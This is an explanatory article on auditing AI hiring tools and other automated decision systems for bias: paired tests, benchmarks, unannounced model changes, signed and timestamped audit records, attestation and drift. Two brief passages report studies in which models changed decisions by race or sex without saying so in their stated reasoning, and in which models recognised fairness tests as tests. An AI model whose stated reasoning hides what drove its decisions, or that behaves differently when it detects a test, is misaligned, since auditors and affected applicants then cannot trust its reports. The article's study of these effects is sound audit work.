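In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, on 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates. The model advanced only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points with an interval of 1.82 to 2.43. Because the four pairs for each job advertisement are not fully independent, the researchers calculated the interval by resampling whole advertisements. In this case, the simple formula that treats pairs as independent gives the same interval.

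A tester who finds no gap should check that the test could have found one. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, added artificial gaps to some of their data. Their analysis estimated an added gap of 0.50 places in a ranking of four candidates at 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish added gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 places from zero.

A tool can pass a paired test and still have a low impact ratio. If it favours graduates of universities that few Black applicants attended, both copies of a CV get the same benefit and the paired gap is zero, but the impact ratio for real applicants could be low. Removing names from CVs may not prevent bias either. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised CVs that contained subtle social and cultural clues, and the models still tended to rank eight groups in a similar order. An employer should use both paired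 tests and impact ratios, and vary clues other than the name in some of the pairs.

### What the hiring studies found

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether results from simple paired tests hold under more realistic conditions. They took real CVs from information technology, changed the names, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every set of instructions included a warning against discrimination. With little other context, the gaps in interview rates were about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added a company's name, its location, and a description of its culture from its public careers page.

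When given details from Meta's page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended Black candidates 6 to 9 points more often than White candidates with the same CV. For Mistral Small, a smaller model that anyone can download, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. Gaps between men and women favoured women and were generally smaller. These gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers removed the page's language about diversity, which suggests that this language doesn't explain their direction.

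The effects of other changes would have been hard to predict. When the researchers asked the three larger models to explain their reasoning before deciding, the racial gap disappeared. It returned when they added an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. For this condition they had to replace Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected almost everyone, with an older version.

Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the researchers changed the candidate's apparent race or sex, but neither appeared in its written reasoning. An employer that reviewed only the reasoning would have missed the bias.

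Later studies differ on both the size and the direction of the gaps.

| Study | Models | What the models decided | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Seven or more, from 2024 and 2025 | Whether to interview | With company details, gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates |
| Gao and colleagues | 14, from 2023 to 2026 | Whether to arrange a phone screen | GPT-3.5 favoured White candidates by 2.1 points; later models showed no clear gap or favoured Black candidates by up to 3.0 points |
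| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five current models, including Claude Sonnet 5 | Rating, shortlisting and ranking | None of 36 planned comparisons, across hiring, lending and medical triage, was significant after correction |
| Keita and colleagues | Five, mostly older | Estimated salary | Estimates 1.0 to 2.8 per cent higher for men |

The salary result conflicts with the others less directly than it seems to. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, and the male and female versions differed in descriptive wording as well as in names and pronouns. In a separate experiment on 300 CVs, they held the wording constant. A male name, title and pronoun then raised the salary estimate in three of four models that played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four that played a senior expert. Where the researchers could detect this effect, it explained roughly a third to three-fifths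 of the original salary gap. A model could also favour women for interviews and still suggest lower salaries for them, so an employer that uses a tool for both tasks needs to test both.

The null result from Vohra and Ravikiran is encouraging because it covers current models and has a stated sensitivity. In hiring, the data ruled out an average penalty for Black candidates of more than about 0.05 places in a ranking of four. But the instructions were short and included no careers-page text, so the result does not show that newer models would pass the Meta test. Gao and colleagues named the company in each advertisement but left out its culture description and set no 10 per cent limit. The evidence that context matters therefore comes mostly from 2025 models, and an employer should check whether it matters for its own tool.

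Vohra and Ravikiran also came close to reporting a false result. When they reworded the instructions, the models appeared to rate Black candidates much lower than before. But the two groups had received different applications in that part of the test, and when the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the effect nearly disappeared. The order of the list was a more persistent problem. Candidates at the top gained 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to the largest demographic one. If a tool ranks several people at once, the tester should rotate their order so that no group appears first more often than another.

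### Benchmarks in system cards

An employer may be able to find bias results for its supplier's model without running a test. Suppliers publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, for example, has a section on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ).

BBQ consists of multiple-choice questions about short passages. In an example from the UK AI Security Institute's page on *BBQ*, the question is whether a grandfather or a grandson was uncomfortable using a phone. The passage does not give the answer, so the correct choice is "Can't be determined", and a model that picks the grandfather has relied on a stereotype. According to the page, GPT-4o-mini answered 76.6 per cent of 3,680 questions correctly in July 2025, with a standard error of 0.7 points.

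If a newer model scores 99 per cent on the benchmark, that is good evidence that it rarely fills gaps in a short passage with stereotypes. The score doesn't show how the model will treat two equally qualified applicants, because a hiring tool has to score or rank people and usually can't answer "can't be determined". The benchmark also omits the vendor's instructions, the job description and the employer's cut-off. Karvonen and Marks changed the gap by several points with that kind of context alone.

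Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found negligible bias in a model's benchmark answers but marked bias in its advice on salary negotiations. A model may also behave differently when the input looks like a test. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models sets of applications that differed only in the name, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and the models ranked them all equal every time. When the researchers later asked what the requests with different hobbies or neighbourhoods had been for, the models described them as tests of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. This suggests that obvious tests reveal little, but it does not prove that the models were hiding a preference, because they may have tied the candidates simply because the applications were otherwise identical.

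System-card results can help a supplier choose between models, since it can put the same questions to each one. A poor score is a reason to look more closely. An employer that wants evidence about its own applicants needs to test the deployed tool.

### When the supplier changes the model

A product name can stay the same while the model behind it changes. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences in how they handled mathematics, sensitive questions and computer code. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study compared versions that were openly different. The study therefore shows the risk of relying on a product name, but it is not evidence of secret changes to a fixed version.

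Chauvin and colleagues tested directly for unannounced changes. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints, each consisting of one model hosted by one company. They recorded the probabilities of the most likely first pieces of the reply and flagged a change when these moved far outside their usual range. They found 37 suspected changes, about 0.9 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four were in models that anyone can download and many companies host. They found none in the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI. Two companies replied that they could not share details. The method detects very small changes, but it cannot identify their cause or show whether they affected bias.

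*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested the same dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for bias in September 2025 and again a year later, using the same 5,400 requests each time. The model read a start-up's pitch and decided how much to invest, while the founder's name and university varied. The nine gaps in the test, taken together, changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). The advantage for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and an advantage for French names over White American ones fell from 0.30 to zero.

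No single gap changed significantly after correction for multiple tests and for the small number of names, and there was no record of which model produced the 2025 replies. The study is fairly good evidence that the overall pattern changed, but weak evidence about any particular group. It was also about investment, not hiring.

Some model changes are public but easy to miss. Google disclosed in a changelog that it has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 8 October 2026. Facchini found that suppliers' stated notice periods for retiring a generally available model ranged from none to six months, and that OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1 although its policy was six. A New York audit can remain valid for a year, so a supplier could replace the model well before the audit expires.

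One product can use two models on the same day. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, safeguards in Claude Fable 5 passed some requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, which changed Fable 5's test scores. The company TokenRhythm Technologies warns in *API-TAIL* (2026) that a supplier could also save money by quietly sending some requests to a cheaper model. It adds that even honest suppliers change sampling settings and default instructions without documenting them.

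### Bias across versions of one family

An announced upgrade can change a bias result much more. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured White candidates by 2.1 points, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black candidates by 0.6, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap. They suggest that suppliers' later training first overcorrected an old bias and then came closer to neutral. That is plausible, but the reversal depends on the result for GPT-3.5, the only 2023 model in the study.

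Newer language models are not always fairer. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) measured stereotypes in characters invented by five generations of OpenAI models. Most kinds of bias fell from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then often rose again in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

A bias can also persist in a different form. In Facchini's study, models from all five suppliers favoured founders from elite universities in every run, whereas the racial gap in hiring changed direction, possibly because suppliers train their models to avoid racial bias but have less reason to remove a preference for famous universities. The older DeepSeek model favoured elite founders mainly in the amount it gave. Among the founders it funded, those from elite universities received about €30,000 more. Its successor reduced that difference to about €9,000, but the gap in how often it funded the two groups rose from 7 to 33 percentage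 points, so a tester who measured only the amounts again would have reported an improvement.

### What to fix and log

Whatever else a dated record contains, a later tester of a language-model system will need the following.

| Item | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Model identifier | The dated version requested, and the version named in each reply |
| Instructions | The full text sent for every request, including the vendor's hidden instructions |
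| Sampling settings | Temperature, reasoning setting and length limit, including any left at the supplier's default |
| Retrieved documents | Copies of the job description, company pages and anything else the tool looked up |
| Inputs | Every CV, and the names and other signals in each copy |
| Runs | The number per copy, with the order and time of each request |
| Replies | The raw text, and the rule for turning it into a score or decision |

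The tester should request a dated version where the supplier offers one, because a general product name may later refer to a newer model. Saving the instructions lets the tester check whether their wording changed between tests. In Facchini's study, the files from 2025 and 2026 were identical, which ruled out a change in wording as the cause of the different results. Copies of retrieved documents are useful for the same reason, since a company may rewrite its careers page between two tests.

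Testers also need a rule for handling badly formatted replies. Facchini's models produced 251 of them in 248,400 requests. One model's badly formatted replies were concentrated among particular groups of founders and times of day, so excluding them would have exaggerated the advantage of elite universities. Facchini instead used one fixed rule to recover the decisions from these replies.

Even with a complete log, it may not be possible to repeat a test exactly. OpenAI plans to shut down the version of GPT-4.1 used in Facchini's study on 14 January 2027, after which the saved replies will be the only evidence of how it behaved. An employer that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can avoid this problem by keeping a copy.

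The tester should also run the whole test twice at the start, a few days or weeks apart, to learn how much the results vary without any announced change. GPT-4.1's preference for elite founders was nearly stable over five weeks, moving from 0.37 to 0.38 standard deviations. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol's preference fell from 0.34 to 0.17 over the same period, and within the first run it had risen from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second. The tester could conclude very little from a difference of 0.10 in GPT-5.6 Sol's results a year later, because they had already varied by more than that.

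## Writing a dated record that can be checked later

The employer in the opening example published an impact ratio of 0.84 in spring 2026. A reader in December can't judge whether that figure still applies unless the employer also recorded what the auditor tested, on which people and with which settings.

### A sample record

In the record below, the counts are the original ones and the other details are invented. A real record would list every group, and for a language model it would also include the instructions, settings and replies. The hash in the third row is a short code calculated from a file to identify it.

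| Field | Entry | What a reader could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the test | 16 March 2026, 14:10 UTC | Whether the test came before or after a known change to the tool |
| Period of the data | Applications received from 1 September 2025 to 28 February 2026 | Whether a recent test used old applicants |
| System and version | CV-scoring model 4.2, with the hash of its file; in use since 12 August 2025 | Whether the same model is reading CVs now |
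| Cut-off | A score of 60 or more counts as a recommendation | Whether the same scores would still lead to the same interviews |
| Population and exclusions | All applicants for customer-service jobs in New York, except 14 who withdrew before the tool scored them | Whether the result covers a particular job, and whether the exclusions affected it |
| Group counts | 412 of 797 White and 170 of 390 Black applicants recommended | Whether the ratio and interval are correct |
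| Missing group data | 60 more applicants of unknown race, 28 of them recommended | How far these people could move the ratio (here, down to 0.76, if the 28 were White and the other 32 Black) |
| Measure | Impact ratio, with White applicants, the most selected group, as comparator | What kind of fairness the figure describes |
| Result | 0.84, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 0.96 | How much of the result could be due to chance |
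| Tolerance | At least 0.80, set in a plan dated 25 August 2025; verdict inconclusive | Whether someone chose the standard after seeing the result |
| Tester | Name, firm, who paid, and what access the tester had to the tool | Whether the tester was independent, and whom to ask about the test |
| Signature | The auditor's digital signature, 18 March 2026 | Whether the auditor approved this exact text |
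| End of validity | Any change to the model or cut-off, or 15 March 2027 if that comes first | Whether the employer itself still relies on the result |

A reader can use the counts to recalculate the ratio and the interval, or to work out the gap in percentage points instead, but can't work out the version or the cut-off from them. If the employer raised the cut-off to 70 in June and the record did not list the cut-off, a reader would see an unchanged version number and wrongly conclude that the March result still applied.

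The signature makes a named person answerable for the contents. The EU's Annex IV will require this too.

### Four dates that are easy to confuse

The applicant reading the report in December could come across several dates. The employer collected the data between September 2025 and February 2026, the auditor ran the test on 16 March, and the employer published the report on 2 April. Version 4.2 was in use from 12 August 2025 until 9 June 2026, when the vendor retrained the model. The June date matters most to her because it means the auditor tested a different version from the one that processed her CV.

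The publication date is the least informative of the four, and often the easiest to find. A reader who saw only "April 2026" would not know that some of the applicants had applied seven months earlier. The gap can be much longer. The auditor signed HackerRank's 2024 report 14 months after the test ran. New York's one-year limit starts on the date of the audit, so an employer that counted from publication would keep using this tool 17 days too long.

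The tester should compare the dates of the data with the dates when the version was in use. Suppose version 4.2 had replaced version 4.1 on 1 December 2025. Half of the six months of decisions would have come from version 4.1, and the label "version 4.2" on the record would be wrong for those decisions. The tester could report the two versions separately, or run the older applications through version 4.2 and state that nobody acted on those outputs.

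When the auditor signs the record, nobody knows the date the tested version will go out of use. The employer should add that date later in a separate signed note, because editing the original would invalidate the auditor's signature.

### What New York's published audits left out

Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the date they began using a tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find that date in 86 per cent of the 116 audits they examined. They could not identify the job in 62 per cent, or the auditor in 3.4 per cent.

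Employers and auditors also often overwrote the previous year's audit by posting the new one at the same web address. The researchers began saving permanent copies, but one report disappeared from its website before they had saved it, so they had to drop it from their dataset. An employer may overwrite an audit just to keep its website tidy, but an applicant who was rejected while that audit was current can no longer see it.

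The researchers could not find a 2024 follow-up for 12 of the 25 reports from 2023, perhaps because the employer broke the yearly rule, stopped using the tool or moved the page. Where both reports existed, the lack of version numbers meant the researchers could not tell whether the tool had changed substantially, so changes in the selection rates were hard to interpret.

The identical results published under different employers' names all came from one auditor, DCI Consulting Group, and may have resulted from lawful data sharing. If each test had its own number, and every employer relying on a test published its number, readers could tell when two employers had posted the same test.

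Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit each audit to the enforcement agency, which would keep all of them on a public page. They also want employers to keep old audits online, give each new one its own web address, and use a machine-readable format with fields for the tool's version, the date it was first used, and the period the data covers. The public archive is probably the most valuable of these proposals, because an employer could not quietly alter the agency's copy. The researchers know of no such archive in New York, but an employer can get some of the same protection from existing technology.

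### Proving when a record existed

Anyone can type an old date into a new file. The auditor in the example can make the record's date much harder to fake with the following steps.

1. On 18 March 2026, the auditor signs the finished record and calculates its hash with SHA-256, a public formula that turns any file into a string of 64 characters. Suppose the string begins 7d41. Changing a single digit in the record would produce a completely different string, and it should be practically impossible to construct another file with the same one.
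2. The auditor sends the hash, but not the record, to a timestamping authority. The authority adds the time and a serial number, signs the result and returns it as a token.
3. The auditor enters the hash in an append-only log, a public list to which people can add entries but from which nobody can remove them unnoticed. The log's operator returns a signed receipt.
4. In December, a reader downloads the record, recalculates its hash and compares it with the token and the receipt. If the employer had changed 170 to 180 in the meantime, the strings would not match.

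The second step follows RFC 3161, *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, by Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001). The authority never receives the record, does not name whoever sent the hash, and must sign with a key that it uses for nothing else. The standard's two example hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1, are no longer safe, but the procedure works with newer ones.

A timestamp can become unreliable because the key used to sign it has a limited life, and a thief who stole the key could issue backdated timestamps. Adams and colleagues therefore recommend timestamping an old timestamp again later, and suggest getting timestamps from two authorities to protect against key theft. An employer that has to keep a record for ten years should plan to renew its timestamp.

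#### How the log works

Unlike a timestamp alone, a log lets readers see which records an auditor has registered. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) set out a standard for such logs in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. They wrote it with software components in mind, but the log accepts signed statements of any kind, including audit reports.

One common design combines the hashes in pairs. With eight entries, the operator combines the eight hashes into four, the four into two and the two into one, then signs the final hash. To prove that the eighth entry is in the log, a receipt needs only three other hashes: those of the seventh entry, of the fifth and sixth combined, and of the first four combined. A reader who has the eighth record can use these to recalculate the final hash and compare it with the signed one. For a log of about a million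 records, 20 hashes are enough. If the operator altered an old entry, the final hash would change, and people who held earlier receipts could prove the change.

An auditor who later finds a mistake registers a corrected record under the same subject, and the original stays in the log. A New York employer using such a log could still replace the audit on its website, but the log would keep evidence that the old one existed. The log's operator might try to show different lists to different people, so Birkholz and colleagues allow an issuer to register the same statement in several independent logs.

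#### What the timestamp and log do not prove

The token proves that this exact file existed by 18 March 2026. It does not prove that the auditor ran the test that week, because the file could describe a much older test. The test could also be worthless, such as one that uses random scores. Birkholz and colleagues state that registration proves only who made a statement, not whether it is accurate.

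A timestamp also doesn't prove that the employer kept its unfavourable results. It could commission five tests and register only the best one. Registering the test plan before the data exist partly addresses this. The plan in the sample record is dated 25 August 2025, a week before the first application, so the employer could not have chosen the measure or the tolerance to suit the results. If no result followed, a reader could see that one was missing. An employer could still register several plans and report on one, but anyone could find the other plans in the log and ask about them.

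The version number is another weak point, because an employer could hold a valid timestamp for a test of version 4.2 while screening applicants with version 4.3.

### Tying a result to one model

If the record contains the hash of the model file, an inspector with access to the employer's computers can check whether the same file is in use. This check takes little effort and would catch honest mistakes, such as installing the wrong version. An applicant has no such access, and a vendor may refuse to show the file to anyone. Researchers have developed two methods for these cases, one using secure hardware and the other using cryptographic proofs.

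#### Secure hardware

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how some processors can run code in a sealed area that the computer's own operating system cannot read or alter. The processor calculates a hash of the code and settings at the start and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. Someone elsewhere can check the signature and learn what was running.

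Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system for testing language models in this way. The vendor loads its encrypted model into the sealed area, and the auditor loads the encrypted test questions and code, so neither has to show its material to the other. The system runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, questions and code. When a user later sends a request, the system first checks the model's hash and refuses to run any model other than the one tested. Each reply comes with a certificate.

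The prototype was slow and expensive, mainly because it ran on ordinary processors rather than the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run language models. Running the model on ordinary processors cost 21.7 times as much as on a GPU, and the sealed area roughly doubled that. At the measured rates, processing a million tokens (short pieces of text) would take about six days and cost $58, compared with 83 minutes and $1.20 on a GPU. An employer could manage that for one test, but the delay would be hard to accept for every live application. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with secure GPUs to cost only about five times as much as normal use.

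They also had to compress the model, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of questions correctly on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent for the full model. Their system can certify that a compressed model came from a particular full model, so a vendor could test the compressed model and deploy the full one. That seems risky when a bias test gives a borderline result, because Zhang and Chu found that less precise arithmetic changed some borderline verdicts.

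Everyone involved must also trust the hardware's manufacturer, in this case Amazon. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that the signature connects one output with one state of the system, but if the model chooses its words partly at random, an outsider who runs it again on the same input may get a different output.

#### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A vendor could use one to prove that the gap in its model's selection rates between groups is below 5 percentage points while keeping the model secret. The vendor would first publish a commitment to the model, which works much like a hash and makes any later change to the model detectable.

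*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) used this method to certify that a small neural network treats similar people similarly. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) dealt with gaps between groups and identified two ways a vendor could cheat. The vendor could prove fairness on an easy dataset of its own choosing, or prove that one model is fair and then use another. Under OATH, the vendor therefore proves fairness twice, first on its own data and later on real clients' requests. Each client gives the auditor a commitment to its request, so the vendor cannot alter the requests before the audit. The auditor then checks a limited number of the answers, which reduces the work involved.

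Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, avoided individual requests altogether. They calculate a limit on the fairness gap from the model's parameters and from summary figures about the two groups, such as the difference in their average income. A simple case shows the idea. Suppose a model multiplies years of experience by 0.4 and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1 with the usual S-shaped curve, whose slope never exceeds 0.25. If the two groups differ by half a year of experience on average, the scores of the average applicant in each group can differ by at most:

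0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.05

The full method also accounts for how far people are from their group's average, and it covers networks with many layers. It is fast, but the limit holds only if the summary figures describe the people who apply, and national census figures may not describe the applicants for one job well. The employer would also need a separate check that the committed model made each later decision.

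| System | Largest model tested | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| FairProof (Yadav and colleagues) | 130 parameters | About 4 minutes per request |
| OATH (Franzese and colleagues) | 42.5 million parameters | 0.23 seconds per request, plus an average of 9.7 seconds per request at the audit |
| FairZK (Zhang and colleagues) | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds for one proof about the whole model |
| Attestable Audits (Schnabl and colleagues) | 8 billion parameters, compressed | About 48 times the cost of a GPU, and 110 times slower |

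On these figures, proofs are becoming practical for the small models that score CVs or loan applications, but not for language models. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that needs 15 minutes to produce a proof for one reply from a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proofs for a paired test with 1,000 requests would take more than ten days.

Both methods guarantee the calculation but not the data behind it. If applicants' recorded race is wrong, the proof will still be valid but the calculated fairness gap will be wrong. A certificate for the model alone also doesn't cover the employer's cut-off or the instructions that a hiring tool sends to a language model, so the employer should hash and log those too.

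### Retention, confidentiality and legal risk

California's employment regulations now require automated-decision data, applications and selection criteria to be kept for four years, twice as long as before, according to Data Protection Report's *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025). The EU's AI Act requires specified documentation to be kept for ten years but a system's logs for at least six months, according to *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026). A provider that kept both for only the minimum period could, in the third year after a test, have a signed report but no decisions left to check it against. It would be wiser to keep the data behind a test, with names and addresses removed, for as long as the report.

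An employer can make a record and still keep it confidential. It can publish a summary with the hash of the full record, and give the full record only to a regulator, who can recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody has changed the record. The hash of a very short file can reveal its contents, though. If the file contained only "170 of 390", an outsider could hash every plausible pair of numbers until one matched. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing prevents this. Outsiders can also tell from the dates of log entries how often a company tests, which it may not want competitors to know.

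Many employers worry, with some reason, that a record of a bad result will help someone sue them. If an employer signed a record showing an impact ratio of 0.70 and then did nothing for a year, that record would be strong evidence for a plaintiff. But avoiding the test does not remove the risk in California, where employers must keep the decision data anyway and a plaintiff's expert could calculate the same ratio from it.

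In California, failing to test for bias can count against an employer. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry ‘Backdoor’ Mandate for Audits* quotes advice to preserve documentation "to show a good faith effort". This reason for keeping a record is weaker in places without such a rule, where an employer may prefer to test through its lawyers and keep the result privileged. But the employer generally cannot keep a test secret and also rely on it in court.

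An employer that keeps a record should add a second entry on what it did about the result. For the inconclusive result in March, the employer might write that it left the cut-off at 60, surveyed applicants again to reduce the number whose race was unknown, and scheduled a new test for September. It should sign, timestamp and log this entry too, because a court could reasonably doubt an account written only after someone sued.

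## Deciding how long a result holds

The sample record for the March test expires on 15 March 2027 because New York lets an employer rely on an audit for one year. That limit is the same however quickly or slowly the employer's applicant pool changes. Anyone who relies on an old test assumes that the system is still fair because it was fair then. This may be true, but only if the conditions that produced the old result still hold.

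### What has to stay the same

A result applies only to the model version that was tested, which a reader can check if the record names the version. Even if the version stays the same, the following changes can alter the result.

| What must stay the same | How it could change |
|---|---|
| Who the system assesses, and how their data are recorded | An employer advertises in a new region, or a hospital updates its scanners |
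| Base rates | A recession raises loan defaults more in one group than in another |
| The link between the data and the outcome | A gap in employment stops predicting that a new hire will leave early |
| The cut-off and the use of the output | An employer raises the cut-off, or starts using the tool for another job |
| How people behave in response to the system | Rejected borrowers apply to other lenders, which lowers their credit scores |

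Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, report the views of an expert group convened by the UK's medical-device regulator. They use the terms covariate drift for a change in people or their recorded data, target drift for a change in base rates, and concept drift for a change in the link between data and outcome. Several kinds can occur at once. Vaccination against COVID-19, for example, reduced the number of cases and also changed the relation between infection and death. Working out how much of a model's decline comes from each kind is still an unsolved problem.

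Changes in how data are recorded are easy to miss because the people are the same. Rotalinti and colleagues describe an AI system for breast screening that recalled three times as many women for further tests after a software update to the mammography equipment, although the AI model had not changed. An update like this could also create a fairness gap. Suppose a system recalls 3 per cent of women at clinics with the old software and 9 per cent at clinics with the new. If half of group A but a tenth of group B attend the updated clinics, the recall rates are 6 per cent for group A and 3.6 per cent for group B.

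Changing the cut-off can affect the impact ratio more than years of drift. In the earlier example with 1,000 people from each group, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered the ratio from 0.82 to 0.15.

The link between data and outcome can change without affecting the impact ratio. Suppose software screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and half of each group are good candidates. In each group it selects 400 of the good candidates and 100 of the others. The software marks people down for gaps in employment, which used to be a sign that they would leave early. The employer then introduces flexible hours, and 100 women whom the software rejects because of such gaps would now do the job well. There are now 600 good candidates among the women, but the software still selects only 400 of them, so its true-positive rate for women falls from 80 to 67 per cent. It still selects 50 per cent of each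 group, so the impact ratio is still 1.00. A New York audit would not reveal the problem, even if the employer repeated it every month, because it measures the impact ratio and not the true-positive rate.

### When base rates change

A change in base rates can do the reverse, altering the impact ratio but not the error rates, as when the employer in the opening example advertised more widely and drew less experienced applicants from group B. Suppose this time that both groups start with a base rate of 50 per cent and group B's falls to 30 per cent. The tool still selects 80 per cent of good candidates and 20 per cent of unsuitable ones, so it now selects 38 per cent of group B, and its precision falls too:

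group B's precision = (0.80 × 0.30) / 0.38 = 0.63

| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | 38% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 63% |
| Impact ratio | | 1.00 | 0.76 |

The tool used to select both groups at the same rate. It now fails the four-fifths rule but still satisfies equalised odds. Recruiters would probably notice the change, because more than a third of the people it recommends from group B are now unsuitable, compared with a fifth from group A.

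Asiaee and Aryan proved that this pattern is general. They assume that within each group, the data on good candidates look the same as before, and so do the data on unsuitable ones, so that only the proportions of the two have changed. Both error rates then stay the same, and a tool that satisfied equalised odds at the start will continue to satisfy it. Equal selection rates survive only if the base rates happen to change in step:

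change in A's base rate × (A's true-positive rate − A's false-positive rate) = change in B's base rate × (B's true-positive rate − B's false-positive rate)

In the example, the left side is zero and the right side is −0.20 × 0.60 = −0.12, which is the new gap in selection rates. If group A's base rate had also fallen to 30 per cent, the tool would select 38 per cent of each group and the ratio would still be 1.00.

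Precision also depends on base rates, but not linearly. With these error rates, a fall in the base rate from 50 to 30 per cent lowers precision by 17 points, and a further fall to 10 per cent lowers it by another 32 points.

Asiaee and Aryan's experiments fit the theory. On artificial data, the gap in error rates stayed at about 0.03 however far they moved the base rates, while the gap in selection rates grew from almost zero to more than 0.2. They also resampled US census records to change the shares of men and women with high incomes. The gap in selection rates was about 15 points when the two base rates were 20 and 25 per cent, and about 22 points when they were 8 and 45 per cent. In both experiments the researchers built the data to satisfy their assumption, so the results confirm the arithmetic but can't show how often real populations change in this way.

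The assumption could easily fail. Suppose the inexperienced applicants who lowered group B's base rate are easier to screen out than the unsuitable people who applied before, so the tool now selects only 10 per cent of group B's unsuitable applicants. Group B's selection rate is then 31 per cent and its impact ratio 0.62. Equalised odds fails too, because the false-positive rate is 20 per cent for group A and 10 per cent for group B.

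If the assumption does hold, an employer can estimate the new base rate without waiting for outcomes:

base rate = (selection rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) = (0.38 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.30

But group B's selection rate would also be 38 per cent if its base rate were still 50 per cent and the tool's true-positive rate had fallen to 56 per cent. It would then be rejecting 44 per cent of group B's good candidates. The employer cannot tell from the selection rate alone whether the applicants have changed or the tool is at fault, so it needs outcomes for at least a sample of recent applicants, including some whom the tool rejected.

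The table compares the three changes, starting each time from a tool with no gap on any of these measures.

| Change, with a frozen model | Impact ratio | Gap in precision | Gap in true-positive rates | Gap in false-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B's base rate falls to 30% | 0.76 | 17 points | 0 | 0 |
| The same fall, with new applicants who are easier to screen out | 0.62 | 3 points | 0 | 10 points |
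| Employment gaps stop predicting early departure | 1.00 | 0 | 13 points | 5 points |

No single measure detects all three changes, but the impact ratio and the true-positive rate together detect all three. How long a result holds therefore depends on the measure as well as the system.

### Ten years of surgical patients

The most detailed evidence on how real fairness gaps change comes from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used records of 1,739,666 operations on 1,041,947 patients between 2013 and 2023. The researchers built three models to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They based the models' design on a risk calculator that the American College of Surgeons has offered for more than a decade.

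The researchers used 70 per cent of the 2013 cases to train the models, 10 per cent to tune them and 20 per cent to test them. They then ran the models on all eligible operations from 2014 to September 2023 and calculated the results for each quarter, comparing women with men and Black patients with White patients. Race was not an input to the models. Other racial groups were too small to analyse by quarter.

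Each model had a frozen version and an updated one. Whenever an automatic check showed that predicted risks no longer matched outcomes for patients as a whole, a statistical procedure determined how to adjust the updated version. This led to two adjustments for the death model, four for pneumonia and six for readmission.

The frozen models had gaps from the start. In the 2013 test, the readmission model's true-positive rate was 14 points lower for women than for men, and its false-positive rate was 11 points lower. The table gives the main changes after that test. Accuracy here means the share of patients a model classified correctly, and calibration error is the typical difference between predicted and actual risk.

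| Gap | Frozen models | Updated models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, women and men | Widened in all three | Close to its starting size for readmission; widened less for death; no better for pneumonia |
| Calibration error, women and men | Narrowed for death and pneumonia | Stable for pneumonia, but larger than in the frozen model in later years |
| Accuracy, Black and White patients | Widened for pneumonia; stable for readmission | Still widened for pneumonia |
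| Calibration error, Black and White patients | Mostly stable, with a rise in 2023 for pneumonia and readmission | Mostly stable, with the same exception |

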